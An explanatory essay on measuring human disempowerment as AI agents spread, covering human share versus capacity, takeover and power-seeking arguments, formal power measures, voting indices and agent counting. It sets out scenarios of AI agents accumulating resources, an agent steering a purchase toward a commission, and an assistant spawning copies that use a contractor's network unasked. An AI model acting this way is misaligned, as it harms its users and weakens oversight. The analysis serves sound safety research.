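# Absolute and relative measures of human influence as AI agents multiply

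## A falling share and a falling capacity to act

Human disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources and influence what happens around them. AI researchers use the term for one possible result of handing work and decisions over to machines, and they apply it to two different quantities. The human share is the fraction of some total (income, wealth, votes, decisions) that humans hold or direct. Absolute capacity is what humans can do or secure, regardless of what anyone else can do. Until recently there was little reason to distinguish the two, because humans held practically all of the total and their share could hardly change. Once AI systems earn, spend and decide on a large scale, the share can fall while capacity rises. People who agree on the facts may then disagree about whether humanity has lost power, because they are using different measures.

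Suppose a world's output is 100 units a year, and humans direct the use of 95 units and AI systems the other 5. The human part grows by 5% a year and the AI part by 25%.

| Year | Humans direct | AI systems direct | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 155 | 47 | 77% |
| 20 | 252 | 434 | 37% |
| 30 | 411 | 4,039 | 9% |

After 30 years, humans direct 4.3 times as much as they did at the start, but their share has fallen from 95% to about 9%. The share depends only on the ratio of the human part to the AI part, which starts at 19 to 1. Because the human part grows 5% a year and the AI part 25%, the ratio is multiplied by 1.05/1.25, or 0.84, each year, and the AI part overtakes the human part after about 17 years. If the human part grew 10% a year instead, this would happen after about 23 years.

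If the human part instead shrinks by 5% a year while the AI part grows by 13%, the ratio of human to AI is again multiplied by about 0.84 each year, and the human share again falls from 95% to about 9% in 30 years. But humans end with about 20 units instead of 411, a difference the share figures don't show.

The example assumes that a unit buys the same things in year 30 as in year 0. It also treats humanity as a single owner, although a few people might hold most of the 411 units.

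### Why the AI part could grow faster

The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive their environment and act on it with a degree of autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals and adapting as circumstances change. A shopkeeper might tell an agent to keep the shelves full, and the agent might then compare suppliers, place orders and pay bills for weeks without asking about each step. The shopkeeper is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Any measure of share depends heavily on whether these purchases count as the shopkeeper's decisions or the agent's, and the 95 and the 5 above are based on an assumed answer.

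Agents can multiply much faster than people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that human expertise takes years of training and cannot be copied directly, whereas a company can replicate an AI system for the price of the computing power and quickly retrain it for new work. They also expect firms and workers to have less reason to invest in learning a task once people foresee that machines will take it over.

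The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Economic impact of AI* in October 2026 that the memory in AI chips reaching the market through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. It also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the 135 million full-time workers in the United States in 2024 with a hypothetical hundred million AI systems, each as productive as a typical American worker. By that comparison, adding the AI systems would resemble doubling the workforce. However, one agent does not equal one worker, because people and AI systems have different skills, as Epoch AI cautioned in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*.

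### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues described in January 2025 how humans could lose influence without any AI system seizing it. In this scenario, firms, governments and audiences choose AI substitutes one at a time because they are cheaper or better, and human influence gradually declines. The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans keep or even gain wealth in absolute terms but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or can no longer act at all in some part of life.

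In the economy, the relative version is one where the labour share (the part of total income paid for work) drifts toward zero, but people still benefit from growth through the capital they own, government redistribution or a universal basic income. In the absolute version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even as the economy booms. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare the relative version with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. The absolute version is a culture that people can neither understand nor benefit from. In the state, the relative version brings less crime and better services, but elections decide less and less. In the absolute version,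 people live under laws they cannot understand, and officials and machines treat human input as a source of delay.

Absolute disempowerment, defined this way, is broader than poverty, because people could have plenty to eat and still be disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all part in economic decisions to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

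The line between relative and absolute loss of influence is also less clear than the labels suggest. Kulveit and colleagues classify a complete loss of participation in economic decisions as absolute, but the end of meaningful protest against the state as relative. Yet a population that can no longer resist its government has lost an ability outright, whatever anyone's share of influence. They also describe how a relative loss could lead to an absolute one. As consumers command less of the economy's resources, markets may stop producing the expensive goods that humans need. One can accept the definitions without accepting this causal prediction.

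### Power over others and power to act

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) considers cases in which AI systems seize power and distinguishes three losses humans would suffer.

Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, and domination is its illegitimate form. Power-over does not always disempower the people subject to it. Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides on training and positions with the players' consent and for their benefit. On one view, domination can exist even where the stronger party never uses its power, but Bales concentrates on cases where it does.

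Incapacitation is the loss of power-to, the capacity to take a broad range of actions. People suffer it when they can no longer get food and shelter, form social connections or build a meaningful life. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether a democracy or a dictator would otherwise have made them.

Incapacitation is a fall in absolute capacity. Disenfranchisement is closer to a fall in share, because humans' share shrinks as others make more of the decisions. Domination is a relation between two parties, so it fits neither category. A person with a large income can still have to follow someone else's orders. In the worked case, humans are far from incapacitated, but they have lost much of their say over the world's resources. The figures do not show whether anyone dominates them.

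AI gains in power-to, the ability to do things, do not by themselves mean human losses. One quick argument for alarm assumes that whatever power AI systems gain, humans must lose, which Bales traces to an ambiguity in the word "power". Domination always has a loser, because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but power-to need not have one. When a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, for example, the patients gain too, since good health lets them do more. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is about power-to. Money, technology and energy help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them.

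They may still cause losses. An AI system can add to the world's resources, for instance by developing a better way of mining, or it can take from a limited stock and leave less for everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a related problem on a small scale, in which an assistant that helps one user reduces a bystander's influence over a shared space. An AI system can also use its power-to against people, by acquiring power over them or by reshaping the world in ways that suit them less.

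In Bales's view, the size of the loss depends mostly on the scope of an AI system's goals. A system that aims to give sound advice on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, can always use more. Bales regards the evidence that AI systems will have such unbounded goals as speculative. But modest goals are less reassuring when agents are numerous. Bales grants in a footnote that many systems, each taking a little, could together take what people need.

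### Whether the total of power can grow

The dispute over whether one party's gain in power must be another's loss is much older than AI. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Elements of Law* that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". The international relations scholar Robert Gilpin took the same view of power but not of wealth, arguing that two states can both grow richer, but a gain in power for one is necessarily a loss for the other. On Gilpin's view, the 411 units in the worked case are a gain in wealth, and the fall to 9% is a loss of power.

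The American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued the opposite, most fully in "On the Concept of Political Power" (1963). He compared creating power to creating wealth, money and credit. A society can produce more power, so that all sides gain, or destroy some, so that all sides lose. One side's gain therefore need not equal another's loss.

The political scientist James Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, considers Parsons's argument still the most fully developed case that total power can grow, and finds a serious gap in it. Parsons explains how the power of a whole system increases, but not whether the people in it get any of the increase. The gap is more serious if the system includes AI agents, because a civilisation could then become far more capable while its human members gained nothing.

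Read sees more promise in Mark Haugaard's argument about democracy. In his account, the losers of an election accept the result because the rules still allow them to win the next one, so everyone keeps the capacity to act in the future. Read adds that the losers need a real prospect of winning later, not just the formal right to stand for office. If the same side always loses, it is doubtful that democracy expands power for all.

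### Four combinations

Bales describes a case in which humans have a tiny share of total influence but keep a large capacity to act. They keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing civilisation there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. This is disenfranchisement, because humans have lost their say in the broadest course of civilisation, but some would deny that it is disempowerment. Bales leaves partly open whether "disempowerment" applies, because that question is hard to separate from whether the outcome is bad.

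Share can also rise while capacity falls, or the two can rise together. Kulveit and colleagues discuss rules that would protect human influence, such as compulsory human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own, and concede that these will often sacrifice value. A population could therefore regain its share but become poorer as a result. Kulveit and colleagues also propose progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue to redistribute resources to people, which could raise both share and capacity if growth continued. In the table, "up" and "down" mean a change from the situation just before.

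| Human share | Human capacity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | In year 30 of the worked case, a tax moves a tenth of the AI part to people. Humans go from 411 units to about 815, and from 9% of the total to 18%. |
| Up | Down | A government bars AI agents from the freight, hospital and power systems that have come to depend on them. People direct nearly all of a much smaller output. |
| Down | Up | The worked case itself: humans go from 95 units to 411 while their share falls from 95% to 9%. |
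| Down | Down | AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and food becomes unaffordable while total output grows. |

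## How power is measured

The worked case uses resources as its units, but two people with equal resources can differ greatly in what they can bring about. Economists, computer scientists and voting theorists have therefore built more direct measures of power. Absolute measures describe what a person can achieve, and relative measures describe their share of a total or their part in a joint decision.

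An example can help compare the absolute measures. A traveller is at a ticket machine with eight buttons, and each button sends her train to a different town.

### Counting the options

The easiest way to measure her freedom is to count the towns. Welfare economists call the things a person can choose from her opportunity set. If #A is the number of options in set A, the counting rule reads:

A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when #A ≥ #B

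Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three mild assumptions must rank sets of options by how many options they contain. The first is that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since none leaves a choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either one alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this counting rule "naive".

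The rule's best-known defect is that it ignores how similar the options are. It gives a person who can travel by train or bicycle exactly as much freedom as one who can choose between a red bus and a blue bus that differ only in their paint. Single options all count as equal, because none leaves a choice. A train therefore equals a red bus, and adding a bicycle to both keeps them equal, so {train, bicycle} equals {red bus, bicycle}. A bicycle likewise equals a blue bus, and adding a red bus to both makes {red bus, bicycle} equal to {red bus, blue bus}. The rule also ignores quality. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) point out in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that a ranking by freedom of choice alone puts a good single option level with a bad one.

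Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, try to repair the rule by counting only essential options, those whose removal would reduce a person's freedom. An option might be essential because some reasonable person would rank it best in the set. To compare two sets, they pool the options and see which set has more of the essential ones. But the resulting ranking can be circular. Suppose owning a car would make three bus routes pointless, but not a train or a ferry. The three bus routes beat the train and ferry by three to two, and the train and ferry beat the car by two to one. Yet the car beats the three bus routes by one to zero, because none of the routes is essential when a car is available. Puppe and Xu also acknowledge that their rule still ignores similarity between options.

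Another weakness of counting options, which matters more for AI, is that the count includes options that have no effect. A machine with eight buttons has eight options by this measure even if none of the buttons is connected to anything.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure for animals and robots based on what their actions cause. It treats the link between an agent's actions and what it later senses as a communication channel, with the action as the input and what the agent later senses as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, which is the most information about the action that the output could carry.

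The formula starts from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability that result s follows, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. The sum runs over all actions and results. Empowerment is the largest value this can reach:

Empowerment = maximum of I(A; S) over all choices of p(a)

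The measure uses the maximum because it is about what the agent could do, so a traveller who always chooses to go to the same town loses no power.

If she presses the eight buttons equally often, each town has an overall probability of 1/8. Once she presses a particular button, its town has a probability of 1. The ratio inside the logarithm is 8, and log₂ 8 is 3, so she has 3 bits of empowerment. If a new booking tool lets her reach 16 towns in total, she has 4 bits, because each doubling of the reachable outcomes adds one bit.

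Suppose the system behind the tool sends every train to the same town, whichever button she presses. The probability of that town is 1 both before and after she chooses, so the ratio is 1 and its log₂ is 0. She has 0 bits, although she still has all 16 buttons. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) states that for robots, too, capacity is zero where every action leads to the same next state.

Partial control gives values in between. Suppose the system takes her to the town she chose on half of her trips and otherwise picks one of the 16 towns at random. She then reaches the town she chose 53% of the time and each of the other 15 about 3% of the time. After she presses a button, 2.83 bits of uncertainty remain about where she will end up, which leaves 4 − 2.83, or 1.17 bits of empowerment. That is less than she had with the old eight-button machine, even though she now has twice as many towns to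 choose from.

An absolute measure of power therefore already depends on what others do. The probabilities p(s|a) include the behaviour of everyone else who affects the result. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write this out for one human and one robot:

p(s|a) = Σ π(b) P(s | a, b)

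In this formula b is an action of the robot, π(b) is the probability that the robot takes it, and P gives the outcome of both actions together. A change in π alone can reduce the human's empowerment to zero, even if her skills, money and legal rights stay the same.

Empowerment also depends on the time horizon and on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately defined it by the agent's own senses. A neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the effect. The choice also means that if each of the traveller's buttons lights up when she presses it, and the lights count among the results she senses, her empowerment returns to 4 bits even though she can't go where she wants.

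### Average attainable value

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted to test the claim that intelligent agents tend to seek power whatever their aims. To do so, they measured power by how well an agent could do across many possible goals. They did not count the distinguishable results an agent could produce, since many of those are results that nobody would want.

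They represent a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state of the world. V(s, R) is the total reward an agent can collect from state s if it acts perfectly, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. POWER, which they write in capitals, is the average over goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V(s, R) − R(s) ]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control which state it is already in. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

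If each town's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the traveller stays where she arrives, her POWER is the average of the best reward among the towns she can reach. For n towns this is n/(n + 1), or 0.89 for eight towns and 0.94 for 16. When the system fixes her destination, she gets the average of a single draw, 0.50. Turner and colleagues report values that match this formula in their own small example, 1/2 for a dead end and 2/3 for a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places.

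It is awkward that her POWER is 0.50 when she controls nothing. It would be even higher if the fixed town happened to be very good for most goals.

The result also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues show that if the only goal is to reach a dead end, the dead end has the maximum POWER. They respond by proving that in environments with certain symmetries, one state has at least as much POWER as another for most ways of weighting the goals. That is enough to compare a dead end with an open road, but a single figure for how much POWER humanity has lost would be much harder to defend, because someone would have to choose the goals.

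### Reaching one's own goals

The measure of human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) is meant to be an objective for AI systems, so a machine must be able to estimate it without knowing what any particular person wants.

They treat a goal as a set of states that a person might like the world to be in. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that she would reach it if she tried, discounted for delay. Her power adds these up over all possible goals:

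Power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so the measure favours reliable success. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes. With ζ = 2, the first person has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. The second can reach any of four outcomes with probability 1/2, which gives log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

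The formulas in the 2025 paper were chosen to meet a list of requirements. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the power formula above from axioms. The logarithm, for example, follows from requiring that power in two unconnected parts of life add up.

Unlike empowerment, this measure takes human error into account. Heitzig and Potham model a person who usually picks the right option but makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. They find that the best number of options for her is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is her accuracy. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is roughly six. A traveller with these values would press the right button 51% of the time on the eight-button machine and 33% of the time on the 16-button one. Between the first machine and the second, her power falls from 1.08 bits to 0.80, while her empowerment rises from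 3 bits to 4.

Power for a whole population needs another step, because a few people might hold most of it. The 2026 paper combines individual powers I as follows:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

Here ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much extra weight P gives to the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = 2. If one rises to 10 bits and the other drops to 1, their average rises from 3 bits to 5.5, but P halves to about 1. With ξ = 2, if four people have 1 bit each and one falls to 0, no gains for the other three can make up for that loss. Giving the weakest this much priority is a moral choice, and Heitzig and Potham grant that some readers will find it extreme. The formula is unsuited to comparing populations of different sizes, since adding a person with any finite amount of power lowers P.

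### What a person can still guarantee

The measures so far capture what a person can achieve given how the machines around her behave now. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) instead measures what she could still secure if they behaved as badly as possible. Oberman considers an AI adviser that can only talk. For example, a person asks it for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot find the way alone. In the model, the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice, ε (epsilon), grows as she uses the adviser.

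Before defining disempowerment, Oberman sets four conditions for an acceptable measure of power:

- It should not depend on a probability distribution over possible goals.
- It should track the ability to change outcomes, and ignore how good the outcomes happen to be.
- It should be exactly zero when the AI's messages have no effect, and equal the power of an AI acting directly when the person always complies.
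- It should allow a subtraction, so that one number can express how much a person has lost.

POWER fails the conditions on goal distributions and luck, which is why it gave the stranded traveller 0.50. Empowerment fails the condition on subtraction, because a loss of two bits does not measure how much worse she is at getting what she wants. Oberman's proposal does not meet all four conditions with a single measure either. The subtraction condition applies to the human's power, and the zero condition to the AI's, which Oberman defines separately as how far the AI's messages can move the world from the course the person would have taken alone.

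Human power is the value she can guarantee:

W(x, ε) = max over her plans, min over the AI's messages, of V

V is the value, by the standard of a given goal, that a person can guarantee from situation x by choosing the plan that does best against the worst messages the AI could send. Oberman computes V for every possible goal, so one person has more power than another only if she can guarantee at least as much on all of them. Many pairs of people can't be ranked this way. For example, a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have an advantage the other lacks, so comparing them requires choosing a goal.

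Taking the worst case is a normative choice. Oberman connects it to the republican idea of freedom, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, which holds that a person is unfree if someone could interfere with her at will, even if nobody ever does.

Disempowerment, written Dis, is the value the person could have attained alone at the start minus the value she can now expect. Oberman breaks it down as the damage already done to her situation, plus the guarantee she has lost, minus a credit for an adviser that helps her.

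The smallest example shows how much the loss index, Dis, depends on the credit. Each round, a person does either a hard task she values, worth 1, or an easy substitute worth 0. At ε = 0.4, the adviser could steer her to the substitute 40% of the time, so her guarantee is 0.6 per round. If the adviser always recommends what she would have done anyway, she still gets 1 per round. The credit of 0.4 then cancels the lost guarantee of 0.4, so Dis is zero even though she has lost two-fifths of her power as measured by the guarantee.

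Small influences can add up to a large loss over time. If each round counts for 90% of the one before, an influence that redirects 5% of what happens in each round can reduce total value by up to half under Oberman's bound. The model leaves out two other losses. In it, advice cannot change what the person wants, and the baseline is always her unassisted self at the start, although in practice her own skills would fade with disuse.

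The traveller's results on all five absolute measures, with ζ = 2 and no mistakes on her part, are:

| Situation | Options | Empowerment | POWER | Power to reach goals | Guaranteed chance of reaching the town she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight towns, every button works | 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 | 3 bits | 100% |
| Sixteen towns, every button works | 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 | 4 bits | 100% |
| Sixteen towns, the system overrides half of her trips at random | 16 | 1.17 bits | 0.72 | 2.17 bits | 50% |
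| Sixteen buttons, every train goes to one town | 16 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0% |

The guaranteed chance in the third row is 50%, not 53%, because the system could stop choosing at random and always avoid her town. In the last row, the guaranteed chance is zero even if the trains happen to go where she wants, because the system could send them elsewhere.

### Shares and votes

The simplest relative measure is the human share, h / (h + m), where humans hold h of a total and AI systems hold m. A share of resources can differ from a share of influence, as voting shows. Suppose three parties hold 49, 48 and 3 seats in an assembly of 100, and a decision needs 51 votes. No party can win alone and any two can win together, so the party with 3 seats is as useful for forming a majority as the party with 49. If instead two parties hold 51 and 49 seats, the party with 49 has no influence on any vote,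 because the larger party decides them all.

Two standard indices make this precise. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed theirs in 1954. Imagine the parties joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one party is pivotal, meaning that its arrival turns the coalition from losing to winning:

Shapley-Shubik index = orders in which the party is pivotal / all possible orders

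Three parties with 49, 48 and 3 seats can join a coalition in six orders. Any two of them have a majority, so the second to join is always pivotal. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3.

The index named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965, ignores the order. It lists every coalition the other parties could form and counts how many of them the party would turn from losing to winning:

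Banzhaf index = coalitions the party turns into winners / all coalitions of the others

The party with 3 seats could join no other party, the party with 49 seats, the party with 48, or both. It turns a losing side into a winning one only when it joins exactly one of them, which is two cases out of four, so it scores 1/2. The larger parties also score 1/2. If there are only two parties, with 51 and 49 seats, both indices give the larger party 1 and the smaller party 0.

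The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices can give different results. If three parties hold 50, 49 and 1 seats, the largest needs one partner for a majority, and the other two cannot win together. The largest party has 2/3 of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, and the others have 1/6 each. On the Banzhaf index, it scores 3/4 and the others score 1/4 each, so its share of the total is 3/5.

Scores on the Shapley-Shubik index always add up to 1, so one party can gain only if others lose. Using the index to show that power is zero-sum, as Hobbes and Gilpin believed, would therefore be circular. The total of the Banzhaf scores can change. It is 1.5 in the assembly of 49, 48 and 3, but 1 in the assembly of 51 and 49.

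When AI agents are among the voters, human influence depends heavily on whether the agents act together. Suppose 100 votes decide a company's policy. Humans hold 49 of them and always vote as one bloc, and AI agents hold the other 51.

| How the AI votes are organised | Human share of votes | Human Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| One system casts all 51 | 49% | 0 |
| Two independent systems cast 26 and 25 | 49% | 33% |
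| Fifty-one independent agents cast one each | 49% | 94% |

In the last row there are 52 voters, and the human bloc is pivotal in 49 of the 52 possible positions, all except first, second and last. Its 49% of the votes therefore gives it no power against one coordinated system but nearly all the power against 51 separate agents. If those agents were copies of one model and reached the same conclusions, the first row would describe the vote better than the last. Forty-nine humans who vote separately also have no power against a bloc of 51.

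Both indices treat every order or coalition as equally likely. Real parties have allies and enemies, and a party with 3 seats that would never work with one of its rivals has less power than its index indicates. The indices also apply only where a fixed rule turns votes into decisions. When one side can ignore the vote, models of conflict are needed instead.

### Where the measures disagree

Empowerment and the power to reach goals differ most clearly when a person has a lot of influence over things she doesn't care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals, seven switches and three moves. In one arrangement, the human can flip the switches freely but cannot reach any goal. She flips one switch or none at each move, so she has eight options per move and an empowerment of 9 bits over three moves. In the other, the switches are frozen and she can reach every goal, but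 her empowerment is only 3.7 bits. An assistant instructed to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches. Adding switches and moves widens the gap without limit.

Wrong wiring has a similar effect. Suppose each of the traveller's 16 buttons reliably leads to a different town, but never to the one on its label. Her empowerment is still 4 bits, because her choice fully determines the result. But until she learns the wiring, she reaches none of the towns she sets out for. A dashboard that tracked only how much people's choices affected outcomes would not show this fault.

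Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations without useless switches or wrong wiring. Within a typical environment, empowerment and a score that rises with the power to reach goals ranked about 79% of pairs of situations in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The measures are related, but institutions that adopted different ones as targets would sometimes make different choices.

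All of these measures take a person's options and wishes as given, but power can change both. Oberman recalls two arguments for this from political science. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that some power consists of keeping matters off the agenda. A party could have a perfect voting index in an assembly that decides nothing important. Steven Lukes added in 1974 that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they have no complaint. If advertising persuaded a traveller to want to visit the only town her train goes to, she would get what she wants on every trip.

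Absolute measures also do not convert neatly into shares. Suppose a person can bring about any of 16 outcomes and an AI system any of 1,024. Measured in bits, the person has 4 and the AI system has 10, so the person holds 29% of their combined total. Measured in outcomes, the person holds 1.5%. Neither figure is more correct, so any claim that humans keep some percentage of all power depends on the scale used.

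The sharpest disagreement is between measures of capacity and measures of share. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI system built to increase human power might gain even more power than people do. If it does research and tells people everything it finds, it may still be the only one able to understand and use some of the findings. Human power then rises on their measure, while the gap between human and machine power widens. They say it is debatable whether this is a problem when people are also gaining power.

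## Counting agents, decisions and income

The formula for the human share, h / (h + m), needs a number for humans and a number for AI systems. Using counts of people and AI agents has two problems: the number of agents depends heavily on the counting method, and it is a weak indicator of how much influence they have.

### How many agents there are

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could run. It put the output of OpenAI's model GPT-5 at about 19 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 matched the output of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, and at that rate it matched only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Another method, which divides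 OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives about 100,000 workers, 800 times fewer than the first method. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

Operators can also change the number of agents at will. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that because software is easy to copy, a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations grow over centuries. Operators could also delete an outdated mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest version.

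Operators can also adjust how fast agents run. Shulman and Bostrom cite economist Robin Hanson's estimate that running a mind twice as fast would at first take about twice as much hardware. The same machines might then run a hundred agents at human speed or one agent at a hundred times human speed. The number of agents differs by a factor of a hundred, but the daily work is about the same. An operator could also pause all the agents overnight, and it isn't obvious whether paused agents should be counted.

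Even when people can see every machine, they may disagree about where one agent ends and the next begins. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult another company's model, and a group of small, cheap agents probes the router. Three months later, the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the connection. The assistant and its copies could count as eighteen agents, since each had its own task and memory, or as one, since they began as identical copies.

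Arbel and colleagues propose counting a group of AI systems that pursues one coherent set of goals as one agent, however many copies it runs. This fits the company vote in the previous section, where 51 copies of a model that always agree have the power of a single bloc. But researchers cannot yet read goals reliably from a model's internal workings, and two systems can behave alike while pursuing different goals. An agent's developer may also replace its model, instructions and memory one after another, and Arbel and colleagues know of no agreed point at which the agent becomes a different one.

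Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids part of this problem by counting the roles that AI systems fill. If one model on one group of chips talks to users as a hundred different virtual friends, Shiller counts a hundred digital minds. He expects there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but a 95% interval would span several powers of ten. In the median forecast, most are consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. Even a perfect count would be a poor guide to influence, because a game character has almost no influence outside its game, while a single agent that sets prices for a supermarket chain affects millions of shoppers.

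### Dilution and transfer

The human share can fall in two ways. In dilution, the total grows, so each participant has a smaller fraction of it. In transfer, AI systems take over decisions that people used to make. Suppose people make all 100 decisions in some field. If AI agents make 100 new ones, the human share falls to 50%, but people still make 100 decisions. If the agents instead take over 50 of the existing decisions, the human share also falls to 50%, but people make only 50. We can't distinguish the two from the share alone. In the first section's worked case, the entire fall in the human share is dilution.

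There is some evidence that tasks are moving from people to AI. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,106 employed adults said AI now handles at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Ipsos (2026) ran the poll in July with a nationally representative sample. The coworkers and contractors lost these tasks, while the respondents still delegate them. The poll also doesn't measure how much work has moved, because a worker who delegated one small task and one who delegated dozens both count as a yes.

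Dilution matters most when people decide something together, because new voters can outvote a person, while new shoppers don't change what she buys. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman, who also wrote the 2020 paper on digital minds, argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

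Suppose a million people vote, 600,000 for one side and 400,000 for the other. If the losing side creates 200,001 digital voters, it wins by 600,001 to 600,000. Each member of the original majority still has one vote, but their side now loses.

In the earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes copies of herself might have to share her vote with them. With nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote, so copying would not increase her voting power. They argue that people would accept such limits on themselves, since societies would probably restrict how fast people could reproduce if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

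Sharing votes works only if officials know who copied whom, so it depends on solving the identity problem above. It also gives only a tenth of a vote to a copy that has lived apart from the original for twenty years and formed its own opinions. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge the moral difficulty of favouring humans over digital minds of equal moral status, and ask whether doing so would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The problem is still hypothetical for elections, since no country gives AI systems a vote, but less so for online polls and public consultations, which often do little to check who is responding.

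### Scoring one purchase by three rules

It is often unclear whether a decision has passed to an AI system. Suppose a woman's kettle breaks and she tells her personal agent to buy a new one for up to $60. The agent compares 40 kettles, chooses one for $48 and pays from her account. She can return it within 30 days.

One rule assigns the decision to whoever carried it out. The agent compared, chose and paid, so the human share is 0%. Another counts every step separately. The human took one step (the instruction) and the agent took 42, so the human share is about 2%.

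Another rule divides the purchase by whose goals it served. She wanted a kettle and got one within her budget, so the human share is 100%. If the agent had passed over an equally good $40 kettle because the maker of the $48 one pays the agent's provider a commission, $8 of the $48 would have served someone else, and her share would be 83%.

The decision could also belong to whoever could have reversed it. She had 30 days to return the kettle, so the human share is again 100%.

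| Purchase | Who carried it out | Whose goals it served | Who could have reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the kettle as instructed, and she can return it | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The agent suggests the kettle that earns the commission, she taps "buy" without looking, and the shop takes no returns | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| A company's agent rents computing time by the second, as instructed, and nobody reviews it | 0% | 100% | 0% |

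If agents made 90% of a country's purchases in the way the first row describes, people would be counted as making 10% of purchases under the first rule and nearly all of them under the other two.

Each rule gives odd results in some cases. The first would treat an executive whose human assistant books all her flights as having no say in where she goes. The second would credit a child with full influence if her parents chose everything well. The third depends on whether anyone is paying attention. If an agent makes 300 purchases a month and its owner looks at ten, she could reverse any of the 300 but will miss most of the bad ones. Arbel and colleagues describe the same pattern among software engineers, who can review every step a coding agent takes but usually intervene only when the end result is unsatisfactory.

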